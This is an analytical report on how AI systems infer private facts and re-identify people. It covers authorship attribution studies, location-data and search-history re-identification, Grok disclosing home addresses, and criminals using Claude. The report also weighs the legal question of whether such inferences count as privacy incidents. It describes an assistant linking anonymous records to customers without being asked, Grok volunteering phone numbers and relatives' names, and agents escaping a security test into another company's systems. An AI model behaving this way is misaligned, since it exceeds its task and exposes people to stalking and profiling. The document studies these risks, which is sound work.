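If every target has a match, a program with a recall of 45 per cent that makes each kind of error 0.5 per cent of the time would be right about 99 per cent of the names it gives. If one target in 100 has a match, 47 per cent of the names would be right, and if one in 10,000 does, fewer than 1 per cent would be. The program's recall and error rates are the same in all three cases, but when matches are rare, false alarms outnumber correct identifications, as they do in tests for rare illnesses.

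An attacker can respond by raising the threshold. Lermen and colleagues calculate that even if only one target in 10,000 had a match, their method would still find about 9 per cent of those people at 90 per cent precision. The evidence for this surprising result is thin. By the formula, a single wrong name among their roughly 5,000 test profiles without a match would have cut precision to about a third at best, so the 9 per cent must come from a threshold at which the program wrongly named none of them. However, a program that makes no errors in 5,000 tries could easily have a true error rate of up to about 6 in 10,000. At that upper rate, among a million targets, 100 of whom had a match, it would name 9 people correctly and about 600 wrongly.

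These methods are therefore most dangerous when the attacker has good reason to think the target is in the candidate pool, as when a company wants to know which of its 300 employees wrote an angry anonymous review. Someone trying to name every account on a large forum usually has no such reason.

### Naming an author from a single text

Some models can name the writer of an anonymous text without searching. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models one piece of writing and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, no list of candidates and no samples of anyone's writing to compare.

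The largest test used 15,136 reviews of papers submitted to ICML 2020, a leading conference on machine learning. Researchers wrote the reviews anonymously, and the conference never published them. One member of the team had lawful access to them because he had helped run the conference, and he ran the tests himself without showing the reviews to his colleagues. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, named the right reviewer for 55 per cent of the reviews. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 49 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Argon for 38 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol for 22 per cent. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only open model in the test, did so for 5 per cent.

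Fable 5.2 also identified the writers of 31 per cent of recent Reddit comments. The figure was 69 per cent for people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year, and 2 per cent for people who had not posted there. A correct answer in this test was a username, not a legal name, but identifying a username can still do harm. If someone uses a second account to ask about a drug problem, linking the question to their main account reveals the problem to people who know them by that account.

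As with guesses about traits, the model's stated confidence helps separate right answers from wrong ones. Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of 25 per cent or more for about a quarter of the public texts, and 87 per cent of those answers were right.

The models that Desai and colleagues tested can't have memorised the ICML reviews, which were never public, or the Reddit comments written after their training data ended, so they must have inferred who wrote them. But they do need to have learned about the writer in training. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only people's names or usernames and asked how well it knew each person. It then identified the writer of 92 per cent of stories and 78 per cent of public reviews by people it said it knew well, but of fewer than 2 per cent of texts by people it said it didn't know at all.

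More reasoning can help a model identify people when it has memorised a little about them, but rarely when it has memorised nothing. On Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 had memorised a little about, its accuracy rose from 8 per cent at the lowest reasoning setting to 38 per cent at the highest. On accounts it had memorised nothing about, its accuracy rose from zero to 8 per cent.

Some of AI's success comes from knowing who works on what. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 five keywords for each of 34 recent papers about language technology and asked it to name two researchers in the area. One of the two was an author of the paper 12 per cent of the time. The figure was 53 per cent when the model had the title and abstract, and 76 per cent when it read the full text and had to say who wrote it. Reviewers also reveal their identities by recommending their own work. Fable 5.2 identified 80 per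 cent of the reviewers who cited themselves in public reviews and 17 per cent of the others.

So the models combine memory with inference, much as a teacher recognises a new, unsigned essay by a pupil whose other work they have read. If an inference is a fact that appears in none of the sources, naming an ICML reviewer is one, because no public page connected the review with the name. For Gartner's forecast, this means that an attacker may not need stolen data or a database of candidates if the writer has already published a lot.

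### Search histories, customer records and phone locations

Agents can also repeat the older attacks on tabular data without a specialist to write the software. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) returned to the Netflix ratings. They gave an agent a few slightly altered ratings by one person and asked it to find that person among 1,000 anonymous records. With only two ratings, OpenAI's GPT-5 found the right record 79.2 per cent of the time, compared with 56.0 per cent for the 2008 method. This was the most favourable comparison in the study, and a looser setting for the dates raised the old method's score to 60.2 per cent. Claude 4.5 did no better than the old method, at 53.3 per cent. GPT-5's advantage largely disappeared with eight ratings, when both models and the old method scored between 97 and 99 per cent.

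Ko and colleagues also built a test, InferLink, which shows that an AI system can identify someone without being asked to. They made 60 pairs of small tables about invented people, such as a list of customers and a list of anonymous reviewers, with exactly one person in both. In one version, the user asked only an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 still pointed out which anonymous record belonged to which customer in 70 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the type of data, and GPT-5 did so in 0 to 25 per cent. Each table had only ten rows, which makes the match far easier than in a real customer database. Even so, if an analyst's AI assistant points out such a match unasked, it has re-identified someone without an attacker or a leak.

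Results on real records were more modest. In 2006 the internet company AOL released its users' search histories without their names. Ko and colleagues picked 40 histories that kept returning to the same places, jobs or unusual interests, left out people who had searched for their own names, and had an agent investigate. It made 10 identifications that the researchers could confirm from public evidence. Because they chose histories rich in clues, this doesn't mean that a quarter of AOL's users could be identified. They also gave the agent 30 revealing ChatGPT conversations, supplied by at most 12 people, and it identified one of them.

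Location data is a more worrying case because companies already trade it. Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, tested an AI agent on the kind of phone location data that brokers sell. They recruited 43 volunteers in Switzerland and simulated three weeks of movements around each person's real home and workplace. The agent used the coordinates to work out where each volunteer probably lived and worked, then searched public sources for someone who matched both.

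The researchers searched the web themselves and concluded that 25 of the 43 volunteers could be identified from public information. The agent named 18 of these, or 72 per cent. It also gave one wrong name, for a volunteer who could not be identified from public sources. An attempt took 17 minutes on average and cost $2.24. Anyone who can put a name to a location record can also see that person's visits to clinics, churches and friends.

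Thees and colleagues compare their 72 per cent with a 2007 study that named about 5 per cent of 172 drivers from their GPS records. Their agent named 42 per cent of all 43 volunteers, which is a fairer figure to compare because the 5 per cent also covers everyone in the older study. That is still about eight times the earlier rate, but better public directories may explain part of the rise. The simulated data may also have been tidier than a broker's, and the agent could use Switzerland's detailed official register of buildings. With 43 volunteers, the study shows that the attack works but gives only a rough estimate of its success rate.

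### Who can be found

Two results from Wen and Li's *AgentDoxx* (2026) show how strongly success depends on the choice of people. To create a test with known answers, they chose 822 people who had answered questions about themselves on Reddit and linked to their own web pages. A model then used those pages to write an imaginary interview with each person about using AI at work, leaving out names. The five best of the 15 set-ups tested correctly named 47 to 48 per cent of the people. Three open models named 15 to 28 per cent without web search, which fits Desai and colleagues' finding that models remember well-documented people.

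Wen and Li also tried to identify the participants in 1,250 interviews that Anthropic had published, covering scientists, creative workers and many other professions. They found a match that held up in a repeat search for only 43 of the interviews, or 3.4 per cent. They used a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, so a stronger one would probably find more people, but nobody has confirmed that the 43 matches are correct. The gap between 47 and 3.4 per cent is too wide for the choice of model to explain most of it. Everyone in the first group had described their life on a public web page, which many ordinary workers haven't done.

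The models' success also varied by profession. Averaged over all the set-ups, they confidently and correctly named 51 per cent of the professors in the imaginary interviews but only 6 per cent of the actors. A professor's subject, university and publications are in public indexes and together usually fit one person, while dozens of actors share the credits of a single film. Part of the difference may come from the test, because interviews about AI at work left out more of what was publicly known about the actors.

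Senior academics are also easier to identify. Desai and colleagues tested AI on reviews that six researchers had volunteered from their own files. Opus 5.5 recognised 66 per cent of the ordinary reviews by the two most senior researchers and 23 per cent of those by the other four. In fiction, Fable 5.2 named the writer of every story by people whose books had more than 10,000 ratings on Goodreads, a book-rating site, but did so for only 4 per cent of stories by people with no page there.

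The most exposed people are therefore those who have published a great deal under one name, specialists whose work is publicly listed, and regular members of small online communities. Phone location data is easy to trace to someone who lives in a single-family house and is listed in a public directory, but a large block of flats may leave the agent with dozens of candidates.

Someone with a common job and few public traces, who writes short and general posts, is still hard to name. How much they reveal in one place matters as much as their fame. In Lermen and colleagues' test with films, the method correctly matched 3 per cent of Reddit users who had mentioned just one film in both sets of posts, and 48 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more, at 90 per cent precision. People who reveal little may become easier to name, since Fable 5.2 identified who wrote nearly twice as many Reddit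 comments as Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released less than two months earlier.

An anonymous person who is hard to identify can still be mistaken for someone else. In Wen and Li's test, when the right person appeared in the search results but the model still answered wrongly, it usually named another specific person. Six of the strongest set-ups were right about only 18 to 45 per cent of all the names they offered, but 89 to 97 per cent of those they gave with high confidence. A careful attacker would keep only the high-confidence names, but an angry reader trying to unmask an anonymous critic might accept the first name that seemed to fit. That person may never have written about the matter.

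## Who already uses AI inferences against people

Gartner's second premise is that attackers and organisations already use AI outside the laboratory to infer private facts. Language models can also harm privacy without inferring anything, so the cases need sorting first. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, divide incidents involving these models into five kinds. They also used a model to sort 1,322 research papers on AI and privacy by the kind of incident each addressed.

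| Kind of incident | What happens | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated training data | A model reproduces personal details from the text it learned from. | 48.4% |
| Leaked chats | A provider's security failure, policy or confusing design lets others read users' conversations. | 43.6% |
| Leaks through an assistant | An AI agent with access to someone's files or messages passes private material to the wrong person. | 2.0% |
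| Inferred traits | Someone gives a model ordinary data and has it work out a fact such as a person's age or location. | 5.8% |
| Gathered public facts | A model searches public sources and puts together scattered details about one person. | 0.2% |

Gartner's forecast describes inferred traits. Gathering public facts is similar, but it often requires no inference. In one of Mireshghallah and Li's examples, ChatGPT's research tool found the name of someone's cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code. The name could help a thief answer a security question and take over an account, but the tool read it directly and did not infer it.

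The percentages measure what researchers study, which may differ greatly from what happens to people. Mireshghallah and Li think the field has neglected the more pressing threats, but their evidence of real events is much stronger for leaks than for inference. A breach at the chatbot service OmniGPT compromised more than 34 million messages, and a sharing button on xAI's chatbot Grok made more than 370,000 conversations searchable. For inference, they cite laboratory studies and a social-media craze, and they describe some of their evidence on gathering as anecdotal.

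Their scheme also has no obvious place for a company that profiles its own customers, such as a supermarket that works out which of them are ill. For both inferred traits and gathered facts, it lists the person who learns the secret as a malicious user of the model. Criminals, private individuals such as stalkers, and companies profiling their own customers need to be considered separately because the evidence for each is so different. Gartner's release refers mainly to "threat actors", which suggests criminals, but there is less evidence of criminals doing what the release describes than there is for either of the other groups.

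### Strangers with a photograph or a name

In April 2025, people on social media began asking ChatGPT to work out where photographs of dimly lit bars and ordinary street corners were taken. Mireshghallah and Li report that it often answered quickly and correctly. Nothing in such a picture states the location, so the model inferred it. But this was a craze, and they mention no case of a stranger using it to track someone down.

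Later that year, Dave Portnoy, founder of the American media company Barstool Sports, posted a photograph on X of his Florida home's vandalised front lawn. Another user liked the mailbox and asked Grok where the place was, and on 29 November Grok replied with a street address. Wilkins reported in *Grok Appears to Have Doxxed Dave Portnoy's Home Address* that the reply had more than 1.3 million views and was still online. (To "dox" someone is to publish their address or other private details without consent.) Google's street photographs seemed to show the same garden, but Portnoy had not confirmed the address.

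Grok may have found the address without recognising the house from the picture. Portnoy had already said that the house was his, so Grok only needed to find the address of a celebrity whose purchase of a $28 million mansion had been in the newspapers. Wilkins doesn't know how Grok got it. If Grok looked it up, it gathered a public fact rather than inferring the address from the photograph.

The technology site Futurism then tested whether Grok would do the same to people who weren't famous. In *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, Harrison Dupré describes giving it the names of 33 private individuals, sometimes adding only the word "address". Grok returned a correct, current home address for ten of them, an old address for seven and a work address for four. In a dozen cases it gave details of someone else, often with a similar name, so a stalker using it might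 go to the wrong person's home. It also gave phone numbers, email addresses and relatives' names without being asked. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude refused comparable requests.

Most of this was probably not inference either. Sherman (2026) points out in *Dear Chatbots* that Futurism's screenshots show some of the addresses credited to a data broker, a company that collects and sells personal data. Grok was passing on addresses that were already for sale. It may have made small inferences, such as matching a person in a broker's file to someone on a school's website.

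Sherman, who writes for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American privacy group, adds that abusers have for decades used data brokers to find people whom they then stalked, assaulted or even murdered. An address from a chatbot is dangerous for the same reason. AI also makes the search easier, because brokers' sites are cluttered and a chatbot can search several at once and compare the results.

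Refusals by other chatbots offer limited protection. In January 2026 Sherman asked Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI for "someone's home address", without naming anyone, and all four refused. But when he asked Gemini where else he might look, it named several people-search sites. ChatGPT at first described such sites only in general terms, then listed ten data brokers when he asked for them. A stalker could have found the same information with an ordinary search engine, so the chatbots' answers only saved some time.

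A similar problem arose in China in April 2025, when users of the social network Weibo found that its AI search could compile personal details about someone from their user ID. The tool retrieves a person's posts and has a language model summarise them. Mireshghallah and Li report that users suspected it also drew on private posts, which would make it a leak, but not that anyone confirmed this. Weibo has about 256 million daily users, and a stranger could use the tool on a very large number of people without any skill or special software.

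These cases show that strangers can easily use AI to find people, but they are much weaker evidence of how often anyone does so to cause harm. Harrison Dupré asks readers to send in examples of AI-assisted stalking, but the article reports none. The OECD's *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, nevertheless classes Grok's disclosures as harm that has already happened, because the chatbot had given out such information several times. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, relied on press coverage, including coverage of the disclosures in Spain. A tally of incidents would depend on many choices, including whether to count a journalist's test in the same way as a stalker's search.

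### Companies and the Grindr fine

Companies can infer things about their customers from data they already hold, such as purchases, messages or movements. In advertising, many companies also receive data about people who are not their customers and have never heard of them. noyb's *Privacy win* (2026) describes apps that send personal details to thousands of advertising partners, which build profiles of people's interests, habits, location and behaviour. noyb is a campaign group that brings complaints against such companies, so it is not neutral, but advertisers openly pay for such profiles.

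One of its complaints led Norway's data protection authority to fine Xandr 92 million kroner (about €8.5 million) in October 2026 over data from Grindr, a dating app for gay, bi, trans and queer people. Xandr is an advertising company that Microsoft bought in 2022. Grindr sold advertising space through real-time bidding, in which an app sends details about a user to an automated auction and advertisers bid to show that person an advert, all in a fraction of a second. Xandr worked for both the sellers and the buyers of the space.

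The fine depended on a very simple inference, which anyone who knows what Grindr is can make without AI. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000 for unlawful processing* (2026), the authority proved that Xandr had handled at least the fact that someone used Grindr, an advertising ID that identifies their phone to advertisers, and an IP address. None of these explicitly records anyone's sexual orientation, but the authority ruled that the use of Grindr was itself data about sexual orientation, since the app serves a particular group of people.

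The authority fined Xandr for processing sensitive data without valid consent, because it had relied on consent that Grindr collected improperly, not for inferring anything about users. The Board's summary doesn't mention AI or any attempt by Xandr to work out who was gay. Xandr may have done more with the data than the authority has made public. *Xandr deleted Grindr records mid-probe, Norway's NOK 92m decision shows* (Rijo, 2026) notes that part of the decision's discussion of how the company used data to improve its platform is blacked out. Although the case is good evidence that companies share data from which sensitive facts are easy to infer, it is poor evidence that they use AI to infer them.

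Xandr argued that it had only followed Grindr's instructions. The authority replied that Xandr made its own decisions about the data and profited from it. It also found that Xandr had deleted records about its handling of Grindr data while knowing it was under investigation. Xandr could still appeal when the decision came out.

Grindr had already lost a similar case. Norway fined it 65 million kroner in 2021, and an appeals board and later a court upheld the fine, according to GRC Report's *Norwegian Court Upholds Fine Against Adult Dating App Over Data Privacy Violations*. The regulator in that case also reasoned that identifying someone as a Grindr user revealed their sexual orientation.

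In a British lawsuit, about 12,000 users accused Grindr of sharing sensitive details, including their HIV status, with advertising firms before 2020. PPC Land (2026) reports that Grindr agreed in September 2026 to pay £26 million to settle the claim, without admitting wrongdoing. If the accusation was true, advertisers received users' HIV status directly and did not have to infer it. The two other disputes involving the app, from roughly the same years, were about a fact that others could deduce.

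Software was also making harmful inferences about people before today's chatbots. *Shaping the future*, by Fabretti Moraes and Previtali, summarises a study by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Oxford of 321 AI incidents between 2013 and 2023. The study's twelve kinds of privacy risk include combining pieces of data to infer something about a person, linking someone's identity across different sources, and guessing personality or social traits from physical appearance. The summary doesn't break the incidents down by type or give the number that companies caused, so it shows that such inferences had already caused trouble, but not how often.

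Companies are the most likely of the three groups to draw inferences in large numbers, because profiling is an ordinary business activity. Outsiders can usually document the flow of data into a company, but they seldom see what its software concluded or how the company used those conclusions. A customer who sees an advert for diabetes treatment can't tell whether the advertiser guessed that she was ill, bought her name from a broker or showed the advert to everyone in her town.

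### Criminals infer from what they have stolen

Anthropic, which investigates misuse of its Claude models, reported the best-documented criminal case (Anthropic, 2025). Someone used Claude to analyse "stealer logs", the files malicious software produces when it copies data such as browsing records from a victim's computer. Claude sorted the websites victims had visited into categories such as social media and games, and ranked each victim's interests by how often they visited those sites. The criminal then built behavioural profiles of the victims and showed off the system on a Russian-language hacking forum.

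The behavioural profiles presumably involved inference, though counting visits barely does. Anthropic says the method lets criminals choose their victims as well as extract data from them, but does not describe what anyone then did to the people profiled.

In another case that Anthropic disclosed in August 2025, a criminal used Claude to break into networks and steal data. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude analysed stolen financial data to set the ransoms and helped to design "psychologically targeted extortion demands". These are criminal uses of AI inference, but an estimate of what an organisation can afford to pay reveals nothing private about a person, so only some of these demands would fit Gartner's description.

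Both criminals had stolen the data first, whereas Gartner describes attackers who start from harmless-looking information. Both cases therefore began with an exposure.

More recent evidence is also mostly about theft. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Several involved suspected members of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. Once inside a network, such criminals typically go straight to the databases to look for customer records. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology company, including hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers and millions of payment-card records. They also reached systems at an airline that held the records of tens of millions of passengers.

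AI did much of the work in these break-ins, but it mostly searched for weaknesses, stole login details and copied files. One member also ran a shop for stolen cards, which offered buyers the cardholders' personal details and a map of their addresses. That made the stolen records more useful but didn't necessarily add new facts to them.

Governments fit none of the three groups, though Gartner's "threat actors" could include them. In the same report, Anthropic describes suspected Russian spies who took over the systems of companies that run hotel wifi and combined stolen guest information with data from guests' phones and computers to decide whom to target. They were particularly interested in Ukrainian officials and drone makers. Anthropic also mentions surveillance systems built to identify and monitor dissidents, which may be the most dangerous use for people who publish anonymously under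 a repressive government.

Anthropic says that it chose these cases because they were notable and new, so they can't show what criminals usually do. A broader collection covers the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that the most common use, found in 67.3 per cent of the accounts (about 560), was making tools for attacks, such as malicious software. But Anthropic had selected accounts that broke its rules on cyber activity, so malicious software was bound to feature heavily. The collection could miss someone who asked Claude to guess strangers' illnesses from their posts, because that person might have broken another rule or gone unnoticed.

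There is therefore little evidence that criminals infer private facts from harmless data without stealing anything first. The laboratory results make it plausible that they could, and some probably do.

### Whether guessing pays

Probably few criminals use AI inferences against people, partly because theft and ordinary fraud pay better. A thief can test a stolen password by trying to log in, and can sell a working card number the same day. A guess that someone has diabetes may be wrong, and it is worth little until the criminal finds a way to make money from it. A blackmailer who threatens to reveal an affair that never happened will usually get nothing. Criminals also have plenty of stolen records, which often contain the facts they would otherwise have to infer.

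The usual argument is that inference makes fraud more convincing. For example, someone with kidney disease might be more likely to fall for a fake message about a missed appointment at a kidney clinic than one about a delayed parcel. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) extends this argument to extortion. Ordinary ransomware locks victims' files and makes much the same demand of everyone, but a language model could read the files first and tailor the threat to what it finds. In the paper's demonstration, a model searched the emails of the collapsed energy company Enron without human help and found that an executive was having an affair with another employee.

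The argument can be put as a calculation. Let *p* be the chance that a target pays, *v* the amount they pay and *c* the cost of the attempt. The criminal's expected profit from each target is

profit = *p* × *v* − *c*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in 10,000 falls for a general scam and loses $300, and that each message costs a tenth of a cent. The scammer makes a profit of 2.9 cents per target. If using a model to tailor each message raises its cost to 2 cents, and one person in 1,000 now falls for the scam, the profit rises to 28 cents per target. Tailoring is worthwhile even though most people still ignore the message and many of the guesses behind it are wrong.

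The attack loses money if the inference is expensive. The agent that Lermen and colleagues used to name anonymous people cost at least $1 per attempt, which would turn the 28-cent gain into a loss of at least about 70 cents. To profit at that price, a criminal would need richer victims or much better odds, as in the blackmail of a company director. The Enron study reported in May 2025 that some of its attacks were still too expensive to use widely, and predicted that falling prices would strengthen the incentive.

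The reply is valid, but it doesn't fully defend Gartner's account. The same calculation applies whether the model reads public posts or a stolen mailbox, and the mailbox will usually contain more useful material. Cheaper AI therefore gives criminals a reason to make more inferences and to steal more data for them.

A stalker looking for his former partner wants to find one person and isn't trying to make a profit, so $4 and a few hours is little to spend. A retailer already has the data and can run its software on every customer, and a wrong guess may cost it no more than a wasted advert. If only money and time mattered, inference would probably appeal first to companies and to people with a personal obsession, and only later to criminals who attack strangers in bulk.

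### Why most uses would leave no trace

The thin evidence of criminal use is not very reassuring, because such use is hard to notice. Inference leaves less of a trail than theft, and no stolen records turn up for sale afterwards. Someone who infers an illness from public posts only has to read them, as thousands of other people do. If they run an open model on their own computer, no AI company sees the request.

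The victim may see only the result of an inference. When a woman with an illness loses money to a convincing email, the police record a fraud. Neither she nor they can easily tell whether the sender inferred her illness, bought a stolen medical file or sent everyone the same message. A rejected job applicant knows even less, because employers reject most applicants anyway.

The cases described here were discovered in ways that would miss most inferences. Grok publicly posted its reply to the question about Portnoy's lawn, and journalists found the other addresses by testing Grok. Anthropic could examine what people did with Claude, and the person who profiled victims had also advertised the system on a forum. In the Grindr case, the Norwegian Consumer Council had hired the security firm mnemonic to test apps in the second half of 2019. Such tests can show what data leaves a phone, but not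 what a company later infers from it on its own computers.

Collections of incidents have the same weakness. In *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?*, Hadan, Hadi Mogavi and colleagues (2025) studied 202 privacy and ethical incidents from 2023 and 2024, drawn from a public collection that volunteers contribute to. They found that AI developers and the organisations that use AI systems disclosed few incidents, and they warn that problems in internal processes were therefore missing from their data or under-represented. A shop's secret list of likely diabetics is one such problem.

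Even when somebody notices an inference, it can take years to reach an official record. The Norwegian Consumer Council complained about Xandr in January 2020, and the authority issued its fine in October 2026 for conduct that had ended more than six years earlier. At that pace, a regulator would not decide a complaint received today until 2033.

The lack of reports is still some evidence about how common criminal inference is. Suppose each criminal inference has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming public. If criminals made ten, the chance of hearing about none would be 99 per cent. That chance would fall to 37 per cent with 1,000 inferences and about 1 in 20,000 with 10,000. On this assumption, there could plausibly be hundreds of unreported cases and no reported ones, but hardly tens of thousands. The real rate of discovery is unknown and could be far lower, but if criminal inference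 became common enough to rival theft, more examples should emerge even with poor detection.

That reasoning works much less well for companies, because their inferences stay hidden or come to light together. A retailer that marks a million customers as probably ill can keep all of those inferences secret unless an employee talks or a regulator inspects its software.

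## Whether an inference counts as a privacy incident

Gartner's third premise is that AI inferences count as privacy incidents and that someone records them. Companies seldom voluntarily disclose the inferences their software makes about people, so the records depend heavily on what the law requires companies to report.

Suppose a shop's software compares a customer's purchases with those of thousands of others and correctly infers that she is pregnant. It writes "probably pregnant" in her file so that the shop can send her offers for prams. Nobody breaks into the shop's computers, no employee opens the file without permission, and no data leaves the company. Gartner's forecast seems to cover this case, at least if the customer never agreed to such profiling.

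### The pregnancy case under five definitions

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), defines a personal data breach in Article 4(12) as a "breach of security" that leads to the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, among other outcomes (reproduced in the European Commission's *Personal data breach*). All fifty American states have their own breach laws. California passed the first in 2002, and most of the others resemble it.

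American federal agencies follow a definition from M-17-12, a memorandum the White House budget office issued in 2017. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal body that writes technical standards, published a looser one in its voluntary *Privacy Framework* in 2020. The OECD defined an "AI incident" in 2024 to help governments count harms from AI of every kind.

| Term | Operative words | Does the pregnancy case count? |
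|---|---|---|
| Personal data breach (EU) | "a breach of security leading to" loss, alteration, unauthorised disclosure or access | No, because security did not fail |
| Breach of the security of the system (California) | "unauthorized acquisition of computerized data" | No, because nobody acquired the file |
| Breach (US federal agencies) | loss of control, or access "for an other than authorized purpose" | No, if the shop approved the purpose |
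| Privacy event (NIST) | "problematic data actions" | Yes, if the inference could harm her |
| AI incident (OECD) | use of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" a listed harm | Only if the inference harmed her or violated her rights |

The European definition of a breach covers many causes, including a hacker, a clerk who emails the wrong person and a fire that destroys the only copy of a file. But it requires a security failure. The Munich lawyer Thomas Helbing explains in *Personal Data Breach (Article 4(12) GDPR)* that a company that processes data without a legal basis infringes the GDPR but does not necessarily cause a breach. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of EU privacy regulators, likewise describes a breach as "a security incident" in *Personal data breaches*.

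An AI system can cause a breach in this sense without inferring anything. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal cybersecurity test in July 2026, got into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face and retrieved a small amount of private information. If that information included personal data, the incident was a breach, even though no person had planned it.

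California's breach law is narrower. It covers only a login with its password, or a person's name together with an item from a list that includes identity numbers, payment details and medical information. "Medical information" includes a person's physical condition, so if a thief copied the shop's list of pregnant customers, the shop would probably have to notify those customers.

Under the federal definition, the answer depends on who gave permission. Suppose an analyst at the shop used the same software, out of curiosity, to find out whether her neighbour was pregnant. She had permission to use the data, but not for that, so her search would be a breach. When the shop runs the software on every customer as a matter of policy, the purpose is authorised, and the same conclusion about the same woman isn't a breach. (The memorandum binds only federal agencies, so for a shop this is a comparison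 and has no legal force.)

NIST's definition of a "privacy event" is the closest to what Gartner describes. It covers problematic data actions, which are operations on data, including generating it, that could have an adverse effect on someone. One of the problems NIST lists is "unanticipated revelation", in which the analysis of large data sets unexpectedly exposes something about a person. The shop's inference fits that well. However, the definition also covers the *potential* occurrence of a problematic action, so a shop whose software might infer pregnancies has arguably had a privacy event before it infers any. That suits a company looking for risks in its own systems, but it wouldn't work for counting incidents.

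The OECD's list of harms includes injury to health, violations of human rights and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. If the shop had no valid permission to process health data, its inference probably counts as an incident in the EU, where the protection of personal data is a fundamental right. If the customer had agreed to the profiling and no harm followed, there was no incident. The OECD uses the separate term "AI hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to harm but haven't.

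Three of these five definitions exclude the shop's inference, and only those three come with a duty to notify someone. NIST's framework is voluntary, and the OECD's public monitor relies on news coverage, which a correct guess in a marketing database is unlikely to attract.

### A partial exception in the AI Act

EU law has one reporting duty that doesn't require a security failure. The AI Act obliges makers of "high-risk" AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. A serious incident includes an infringement of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, even if the system only indirectly led to it. High-risk systems include software used for hiring and for pricing life and health insurance.

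Once those rules apply, an inference could be reportable in itself. If a hiring system inferred that an applicant was pregnant and marked her down for it, that would be illegal discrimination, and the maker would have to report it after learning of the link between the system and the discrimination. Many cases won't meet that condition, because the maker usually doesn't see individual decisions and the applicant usually doesn't know why she was rejected. Software that chooses which adverts a shop sends isn't generally on the list.

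### How EU law protects inferred data

The law can protect an inference without requiring anyone to report it. The shop may have broken the GDPR when it inferred the pregnancy, and a regulator could fine it. But no breach occurred, so the 72-hour deadline for reporting breaches never began.

The GDPR covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, whether the person supplied it or someone inferred it. It gives extra protection to sensitive data, which a company may process only under a few exceptions, such as the person's explicit consent. Sensitive data includes health data. *Data concerning health*, from the EU Agency for Railways, uses the GDPR's wording to define this as data related to physical or mental health that reveals someone's "health status". A note that a named customer is probably pregnant easily fits that definition. A further question is whether the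 purchases from which the software inferred the pregnancy are also health data.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, dealt with a similar problem in 2022 in case C-184/20. Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published much of each declaration online. The director of an environmental organisation refused to file one. The form asked for the name of the declarant's spouse or partner, which often indicates the partner's gender. Readers of the website could therefore deduce many officials' sexual orientation, although the form didn't ask for it.

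The Court held that sensitive data includes data from which someone can deduce a sensitive fact, as well as data that states one. Publishing the name of an official's partner therefore counts as processing sensitive data if readers can discover the official's sexual orientation by "comparison or deduction". The Court reasoned that a narrower reading would defeat the purpose of the extra protection, because the harm to the official is the same whether the fact is stated or deduced.

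The ruling concerned a public body that published information from which readers had to draw the conclusion themselves. The shop drew the conclusion itself and wrote it down, so the case against it is stronger. Norway's privacy regulator reasoned similarly when it treated the use of Grindr as data about sexual orientation.

Two later rulings extended the principle to companies and to uncertain inferences. *Meta Platforms* (2023) concerned Facebook's collection of data about users' visits to other websites and apps, such as dating sites. The Court held that the extra protection applies whether or not the information revealed about the user is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to discover anything sensitive. *Lindenapotheke* (2024) concerned a pharmacist who sold medicines through Amazon. The Court ruled that the customers' orders were health data even though some customers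 might have been buying for someone else.

These rulings establish that a wrong inference about someone's health can be as unlawful under EU law as a correct one, a point Gartner leaves open. They would help the woman in the earlier example, whose supermarket marks her as diabetic because she shops for her father. It is less clear how far the reasoning in *Lindenapotheke* extends beyond medicines. A supermarket would argue that buying foot cream is much weaker evidence about a customer's health than buying a drug that only pharmacies may sell.

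That uncertainty is the main weakness of the Court's approach. If data is sensitive whenever someone can deduce a sensitive fact from it, a surname, a grocery order or a holiday photograph may be sensitive. Solove argued in *Data Is What Data Does* (2024) that almost any personal data can support such inferences, so a separate category of sensitive data no longer makes sense, and the law should instead regulate harmful uses. The Court hasn't limited the category by setting a minimum probability for the inference. As AI gets better at inferring facts from weak clues, the category will grow, and companies and regulators may respond by ignoring marginal cases.

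### California and Colorado

The California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's general privacy law, explicitly counts inferences as personal information when a business draws them from other personal information to build a profile of a consumer's preferences, characteristics, behaviour and similar traits. In 2022 the state's attorney general issued an opinion that consumers who ask what a business knows about them are entitled to see its inferences, including those it generated itself. The lawyer Jennifer Dickey, writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that this applies even to inferences from public information.

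The pregnant customer could therefore ask a large Californian shop for her file and find the note, but she might not be able to have it deleted. The right to deletion covers information that a business collected *from* the consumer, and she never told the shop that she was pregnant. She can also tell the shop to limit its use of sensitive information such as health data, but only if the shop handles that data to infer characteristics about her.

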